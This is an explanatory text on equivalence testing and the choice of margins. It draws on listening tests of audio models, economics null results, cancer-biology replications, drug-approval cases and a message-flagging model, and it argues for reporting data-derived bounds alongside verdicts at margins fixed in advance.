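In the listening test from *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, 11 people rated the small model and GPT-4o mini on 30 requests to adjust the sound of a recording. The small model averaged 3.04 out of 5 and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92. The difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models pass as equivalent at the chosen margin of 0.25 but would fail at 0.2.

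At the usual 5% level, the models test as equivalent and not as different, even though the 90% interval used for the equivalence test excludes zero. The ordinary test for a difference uses the 95% interval, which runs from −0.020 to 0.250 and includes zero (p = 0.095). The upper end of that interval equals the margin to three decimal places, so the equivalence result under the EMA's stricter 95% rule would depend on rounding.

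The gap and the uncertainty contribute almost equally to the margin needed here. With a margin of 0.2, more ratings could show equivalence if the true difference is close to 0.115. With a margin of 0.1, more ratings would probably confirm that the small model's lead exceeds the margin.

The lower end of the 90% interval is above zero, so the small model passes a non-inferiority test at any margin. For someone who wants to replace GPT-4o mini with this cheaper model, the choice between margins of 0.2 and 0.25 therefore matters only if a better score would also be a problem.

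The published interval is probably too narrow. The analysis allowed for differences in listeners' harshness and requests' difficulty, but not for one model doing consistently better on particular requests. Each model chose one setting per request, so if a setting was poor, all 11 listeners heard the same mistake. If the 11 rating differences for a request have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance of the estimated difference doubles. The 90% interval then runs from about −0.05 to 0.28, and the equivalence test fails at a margin of 0.25. Adding listeners would help little, because the main shortage would be of requests.

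### Null results in economics

Evidence from many studies suggests that imprecision is a common reason for failing an equivalence test. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, examined 876 estimates from 81 articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. The articles used these estimates to support 135 claims that one thing had no effect on another or that the two were unrelated.

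Fitzgerald tested the estimates at two margins, a correlation of 0.1 and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. More than 69% failed the equivalence test at the first margin and more than 39% at the second. The margins are about equally strict when comparing two groups of equal size but can differ in strictness for other kinds of estimate, which may help explain the gap between the failure rates. When Fitzgerald averaged the results in different ways, including by claim, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 63%.

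Widening the margin lowers the failure rate only slowly. In a survey of 62 researchers, the median respondent considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable. Reaching that rate would require a margin of about 0.317 on the correlation scale, which is larger than nearly three quarters of published effects in economics, so economists would have to treat those effects as negligible.

One of the articles reported a trial that increased sleep by 27 minutes a night among about 400 people in Chennai, India. Its abstract said that this had "no detectable effects" on thinking, productivity, decisions or well-being. Of the estimates behind that claim, 28% failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and 71% failed with a margin of 0.1 in correlation. Some of the effects may well be negligible, but the trial was too imprecise to show that all of them are.

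Fitzgerald also split the smallest passing margins into gap and uncertainty, and found that uncertainty was the larger part across the whole range of estimates. This is partly because the sample included only non-significant results. In a large study, an estimate that is not significant at the 5% level is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, while half the width of the 90% interval is always 1.645 standard errors. Uncertainty therefore makes up at least 1.645/(1.96 + 1.645), or 46%, of the smallest passing margin for any such result. The failure rates do not have this limitation, because a precise study with a non-significant result would pass at both margins, and many of these studies did not.

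In a second sample, even a wide margin was often not wide enough to establish equivalence. Economists often compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as an income limit for a benefit. They check that the number of people does not jump at the cutoff, since a jump could mean that people manipulated which side they were on. In 36 published papers, Fitzgerald found that 44% of these checks could not rule out a 50% increase. Few researchers would call an increase that large negligible, so the checks that failed could not provide the intended reassurance.

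### Replications of null results

Small studies can also make null results look more reproducible than they are. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments from well-known papers, including 15 effects that the original researchers had interpreted as null. One of the project's criteria counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 met it. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) points out that a team could nearly always meet this criterion by making the replication small enough.

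They reanalyzed the 15 pairs and required both the original study and the replication to pass TOST. With a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which a textbook on equivalence testing calls liberal, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed. They then varied the margin:

- At every margin up to 1 standard deviation, fewer than half of the pairs passed.
- Matching the original count of 11 successes took a margin of more than 2 standard deviations.

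If two groups differ by 2 standard deviations and their scores are normally distributed, about 98% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, which no one would describe as the absence of an effect. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the margin of 0.74 after the experiments were over, and say that specialists should ideally have set a margin for each experiment in advance. This is less of a concern because they also analyzed other margins and found a low success rate across the whole plausible range.

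Two of the pairs show why a single count can be misleading. In one, both studies found small effects and had fairly large samples. The replication passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.74 (p = 0.04) and the original narrowly failed (p = 0.06), so a slightly wider margin would have made the pair a success. In the other, the samples were very small and both estimates were beyond the margin, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.88. The project's criterion had counted both pairs as successful replications. A specialist could reasonably argue for a margin slightly above 0.74 for the first pair, but the second needs a much larger experiment before arguing about the margin would be useful.

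## Choosing the margin after seeing the data, or reporting a bound instead

Analysts normally fix ε before they see any results, because someone who already knows the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to pass the test. European drug regulators advise companies to specify the margin in the trial protocol to avoid "the serious difficulties that can arise from later selection". Campbell and Gustafson (2020) investigate those difficulties in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*

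Suppose a company wants to replace the model that flags customer messages for human review. If the new model flags many more messages, the reviewers fall behind, and if it flags many fewer, complaints go unanswered. The company runs each model on a separate random sample of 1,400 messages. The current model flags 280 (20.0%) and the new one flags 301 (21.5%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1 to +4.

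The models pass TOST with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. An analyst who picks 5 after seeing the confidence interval can claim equivalence. If the interval had ended at 9, the same analyst could have picked 10 and still claimed equivalence.

### What the 95% still covers

The analyst is making two claims. The first is that the flag rates differ by less than 4 points, the smallest passing margin. A bound computed this way is correct in at least 95% of samples, even though the 4 comes from the data. Suppose the true difference is a rise of Δ points. The claim is wrong only if the smallest passing margin is Δ or less, and then the upper end of the 90% interval is also Δ or less. That happens in at most 5% of samples, because a 90% interval leaves out 5% in each tail. The same argument covers a fall.

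The other claim is that a difference of 4 points is small enough to ignore. The data provide no evidence for this, because it depends on how many more messages a day the reviewers have time for, and that has no effect on the interval.

Calling the models "equivalent" doesn't distinguish between the two claims. Suppose the company would have chosen a margin of 3 points beforehand, but the analyst uses 5 whenever the models fail at 3. If the true difference is exactly 3 points, the models pass at 3 about 4% of the time, but they pass at 3 or 5 about 37% of the time. "Within 5 points" is true every time, but a reader who takes "equivalent" to mean a difference of less than 3 points is misled about nine times as often as if the analyst had used only the 3-point margin.

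Campbell and Gustafson get a more alarming figure because they measure how often the analyst claims equivalence only among studies in which the true difference is at or beyond the chosen margin. An analyst who always picks the smallest passing margin claims equivalence in 100% of those studies, because every study passes. But they make up at most 5% of all studies, so the figure is consistent with the 95% guarantee. The 100% figure is a reason to ignore the analyst's verdict, which would have been the same for any data, but not to ignore the 4-point limit.

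### Narrowing a margin and widening it

European regulators have allowed companies to narrow a margin after a trial but not to widen it. In an example that Campbell and Gustafson quote, a generic drug has planned limits of 0.80 to 1.25 and the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15. The company may conclude that the ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.15. If the interval had run from 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not have widened its limits to fit. (EMA's 2025 draft guideline is meant to replace the document that contains this example.)

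Campbell and Gustafson point out that this rule rewards a company for planning the widest margin it can and shrinking it later. Ng (2003), in *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority*, objects to a similar strategy, in which a company tests a long list of margins and reports the narrowest one that passes. Ng accepts that the list needs no correction for multiple testing, but warns that a second trial may not confirm the finding. If the list has enough margins, the narrowest one that passes is almost exactly the smallest margin that would pass at all. In a repeat trial of the same size, that smallest margin is as likely to be larger as smaller, so the repeat confirms the first result only about half the time.

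Ng concludes that such testing is exploratory and should play little part in a confirmatory trial. Koyama and Westfall examined the simplest case, a trial that tests for both non-inferiority and superiority, and compared it with Ng's advice to choose one of the two tests in advance. Running both tests generally led to smaller losses, except when the two treatments were very likely to be equivalent.

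The 50% figure does not make the 4-point limit wrong, since any limit as tight as the data allow has the same property. But the figure matters to a company planning a second study. If the true difference in flag rates is 1.5 points, another study of the same size has about a 73% chance of passing with a 5-point margin and slightly less than a 50% chance with a 4-point margin.

### Margins chosen late for outside reasons

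Campbell and Gustafson consider the test valid if the margin is completely independent of the data, even if researchers choose it after collecting the data. They also warn that fixing a margin in advance does not make it a good one. Drug regulators have acted on both points.

Two large trials compared ximelagatran, a blood thinner, with warfarin. The researchers set a margin in advance of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots, and the drug passed in both trials. FDA advisers then judged the margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

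A trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza was designed to show that the drug was better than another diabetes treatment, but failed to. The researchers had not set a non-inferiority margin in advance, so the FDA's statistician applied the usual margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of average blood sugar. The upper end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.3, so the agency accepted that Afrezza was non-inferior.

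That late margin is credible because the FDA already used it for other insulins and the person who applied it did not work for the manufacturer. A trial that compared three and five days of steroids for children with asthma had a weaker case. Its researchers also set no margin in advance, and they claimed equivalence using a symptom-score difference that they themselves described as the smallest important one. That difference may have been reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers would have chosen it if the results had been different.

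Campbell and Gustafson recommend having an independent party set the margin. A company comparing models could ask the team that handles the errors to choose a margin without seeing the scores. If nobody can supply a margin independently of the data, Campbell and Gustafson advise reporting the confidence interval alone.

### A bound that readers can use

Koobs and Koning go further and argue that researchers should normally report a bound instead of a verdict. A bound, such as the 4 points in the example, is a limit calculated from the data that the true difference stays below with a stated probability. They think tests at a fixed margin are less useful to whoever has to make the decision, but they do not think the tests are invalid or that people misinterpret them.

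In their main argument, Koobs and Koning assume that the loss from each possible decision stays the same or rises as the true difference grows. The company calculates what the loss from a decision would be if the difference were equal to the bound. The actual loss can exceed this figure only if the true difference is larger than the bound, which happens at most 5% of the time. They show that this holds for every decision, including one the company makes after seeing the data. Earlier work had proved it only for the most cautious decision.

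Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, each review takes 3 minutes, and the reviewers have 15 spare hours a day. A rise of 4 points would mean 400 more reviews, or 20 hours of work, so the company can plan for at most 5 hours of overtime a day. If it knew only that the models had failed the equivalence test at a margin of 3 points, it could not tell whether to expect 5 hours of overtime or 50. A smaller office with 1,000 messages a day can use the same bound to plan for at most 2 more hours of reviewing a day.

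The bound is an upper limit on the extra work. The best estimate is still a rise of 1.5 points, or 7.5 more hours, which the reviewers could handle.

A fixed margin is the right choice when the loss depends only on which side of ε the true difference lies. For example, an outside firm that does the reviewing might charge a flat penalty if the flag rate changes by more than 3 points. The company would pay the same penalty for a change of 4 points as for one of 9, so a test with a 3-point margin would be enough. Koobs and Koning want regulators to stop demanding tests at a fixed margin except in cases like this.

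People can also disagree about the margin because they have different things at stake. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial that compared Avastin with a much more expensive drug for an eye disease. Its margin was 5 letters on an eye chart. Some critics called this generous before the results were out, while many doctors were already prescribing Avastin because it was cheaper. Showing that the drugs differed by less than 5 letters could not satisfy the critics, but reporting a bound of 2 letters on the difference might have.

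The two sides agree more than their recommendations suggest. Campbell and Gustafson accept reporting the interval instead of a verdict, and they cite an earlier statistician who considered the smallest passing margin a useful description of the data. They object to calling it a test, but Koobs and Koning do not call it one.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

The 4-point bound has a 95% guarantee only if the analyst chose the 95% level beforehand. At the 90% level, the same data give a bound of 3.5 points, and an analyst who wanted a smaller number might report that instead. Campbell and Gustafson treat choosing the margin from the data and choosing the error level from the data as the same problem, because in any one dataset each margin has a corresponding p-value. However, a bound calculated from the data is still valid if the level was fixed, whereas fixing the margin and then choosing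 the error level from the data does not give a valid error level.

*Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) warns that tests often become invalid when the error level depends on the p-value, and that this is likely in fields with several standard levels. Suppose the true difference equals the margin, so every finding of equivalence is false and the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An analyst reports a 1% error level when p is below 0.01 and a 5% level otherwise. The analyst is still wrong 5% of the time, but reports a fifth of those errors as findings at the 1% level.

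One way to measure the exaggeration is to divide each error by its announced level, so that an error at 5% counts as 20 and an error at 1% counts as 100. For an analyst who always uses 5%, the average over all studies is 0.05 × 20, or 1. For the analyst who switches levels, it is

0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8

If the analyst announces the p-value itself as the error level, the average is infinite.

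*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) shows that keeping this average at 1 or below, however the analyst picks the level, requires an e-value. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, and it pays $20 or more at most 5% of the time.

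The analyst can reject the null hypothesis at level α if the e-value is at least 1/α, which is 20 for the 5% level and 100 for the 1% level. An error at level α counts as 1/α, which is never more than the e-value. The average count therefore cannot exceed the average e-value, which is at most 1. This holds even if the analyst chooses α after seeing the data. The guarantee is an average over all the levels the analyst might announce, so it does not mean that exactly 1% of the findings announced at the 1% level are wrong.

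For an equivalence test, one of the e-values in Koobs and Koning's paper compares how well three possible true differences explain the data:

e = f(d | 0) / [½ f(d | ε) + ½ f(d | −ε)]

Here f(d | x) is the height of the normal curve at the observed difference d if the true difference is x. The e-value is large when the data fit a difference of zero much better than a difference of ε in either direction. For the flag rates and a margin of 5 points, the e-value is about 17, which is enough for the 10% level but not for 5%. TOST passes at the same margin with p = 0.01.

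The bound at each level is the smallest margin with a large enough e-value. The table compares these bounds with the ordinary ones.

| Error level | Ordinary bound, level fixed in advance | E-value bound, level chosen at any time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 5% | 4.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 1% | 5.1 points | 6.0 points |

Here, the bound that lets an analyst choose the confidence level later is about one point looser than the ordinary bound. An analyst willing to commit to 95% should use the ordinary bound.

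E-values have other uses that may outweigh this drawback. Researchers can multiply e-values from independent studies, so two studies that each give 5 against the same margin together give 25, which is enough for the 5% level. Koobs and Koning also construct versions for data that arrive gradually, which let a company keep adding test messages and stop whenever the bound is small enough. Doing that with ordinary intervals would raise the error rate above 5%.

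### Exclusion bounds for language-model judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows how to report margins derived from the data without claiming equivalence. Zhang and Yang tested whether newer versions of language models score research proposals more harshly than older ones, and found that the answer depended on the model. They also tested whether differences in knowledge explain why two versions disagree, by giving both versions the same facts about each proposal and measuring how much the gap in scores changed.

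It shrank by 0.060 standard deviations, and the smallest margin that would pass the equivalence test was 0.143. Zhang and Yang had not chosen a margin in advance. They call 0.143 an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large, and say they are not declaring equivalence.

This bound is useful even if nobody knows whether 0.143 is negligible. The original gaps were 0.32 standard deviations for one pair of models and 0.26 for the other, so on average the shared facts closed less than about half of the gap. The result applies only to the kind of facts supplied, which a model extracted and which covered about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found.

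Zhang and Yang are less consistent about another result. In an exploratory analysis, giving both versions a short list of a proposal's actual defects closed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than giving them a list from a different proposal. They repeated the comparison on 33 proposals with a third pair of models and got −0.082, with a smallest passing margin of 0.427. In the appendix they describe this as inconclusive, but in the main text they call it a null result and say that the effect failed to replicate. The margin is about twice the original effect, so the replication could not rule that effect out.

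### A margin set from the target power

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, propose calculating the margin from the data and the desired power. Their tests compare whole distributions instead of averages, for instance to check whether a model's simulated data resemble real data. The distance between two distributions has no familiar unit, which makes a margin hard to choose. They set it with this formula:

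ε = tolerated distance + 95th percentile of the noise + 80th percentile of the noise

The noise is the distance that would appear by chance in samples of that size, estimated by resampling the data. The test then has at least about an 80% chance of passing if the true distance is no larger than the tolerated one.

This looks like a resource-based margin, but when the tolerated distance is zero, as in their test on images of handwritten digits, the test passes whenever the observed distance is below the 80th percentile of the noise. This is because the test requires ε minus the observed distance to be greater than the 95th percentile of the noise, and substituting the formula for ε cancels the 95th percentile. In the version that compares data with a fully specified model, passing is the same as getting a non-significant result in an ordinary test at the 20% level. A researcher would reach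 the same verdict by treating non-significance as equivalence, the mistake that equivalence tests are meant to prevent.

A researcher can still report that the distance is probably less than ε, but the verdict adds nothing to that bound. As the sample grows, ε shrinks toward zero, so any model that is not a perfect match will eventually fail. A tolerated distance above zero would solve this, but the researcher would then have to justify that distance. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that their margin still needs "a more intuitive interpretation".

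### When someone needs a yes or no

A regulator must approve or refuse a drug, and an automated release system must install a new model or keep the old one. Neither can act on a bound of 4 points until someone decides whether 4 points is acceptable. If that person wants the new model to succeed and decides after seeing the bound, they can pick a margin wide enough for it to pass. Companies should fix the margin ε in advance for such decisions, even if they also publish a bound.

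A bound does not protect against selective reporting either. Suppose two models differ by the same amount on ten independent benchmarks, and the company publishes only the lowest of the ten bounds. That bound is too low up to 40% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for testing many groups. The 95% guarantee applies to a comparison that the company chose before seeing the results.

A report can give both the verdict at the planned margin and the bound. For the flagging models, it might look like this:

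| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Measure | Share of messages flagged for review, new model minus current model |
| Data | Separate random samples of 1,400 messages per model |
| Observed difference | 1.5 points (21.5% against 20.0%) |
| 90% interval | −1.0 to 4.0 points |
| Planned margin | 3 points, set before the test |
| Reason for the margin | Reviewers have time for 300 more messages a day out of 10,000, and the company would treat a fall of 300 as a sign of missed complaints |
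| Result at the planned margin | Equivalence not shown (p = 0.16) |
| Smallest passing margin | 4.0 points, at the 5% level fixed in advance |

The report should include the observed difference and the interval, because a bound of 4 points could also come from a precise measurement of a 3.9-point rise. If the company hires another reviewer and can now handle a rise of 5 points, it should add that margin on a separate line, with the date and the reason, and leave the original result in place. If it did not choose a margin in advance, it can still publish the interval and the smallest margin at which the test would pass, but it should not call the models equivalent.
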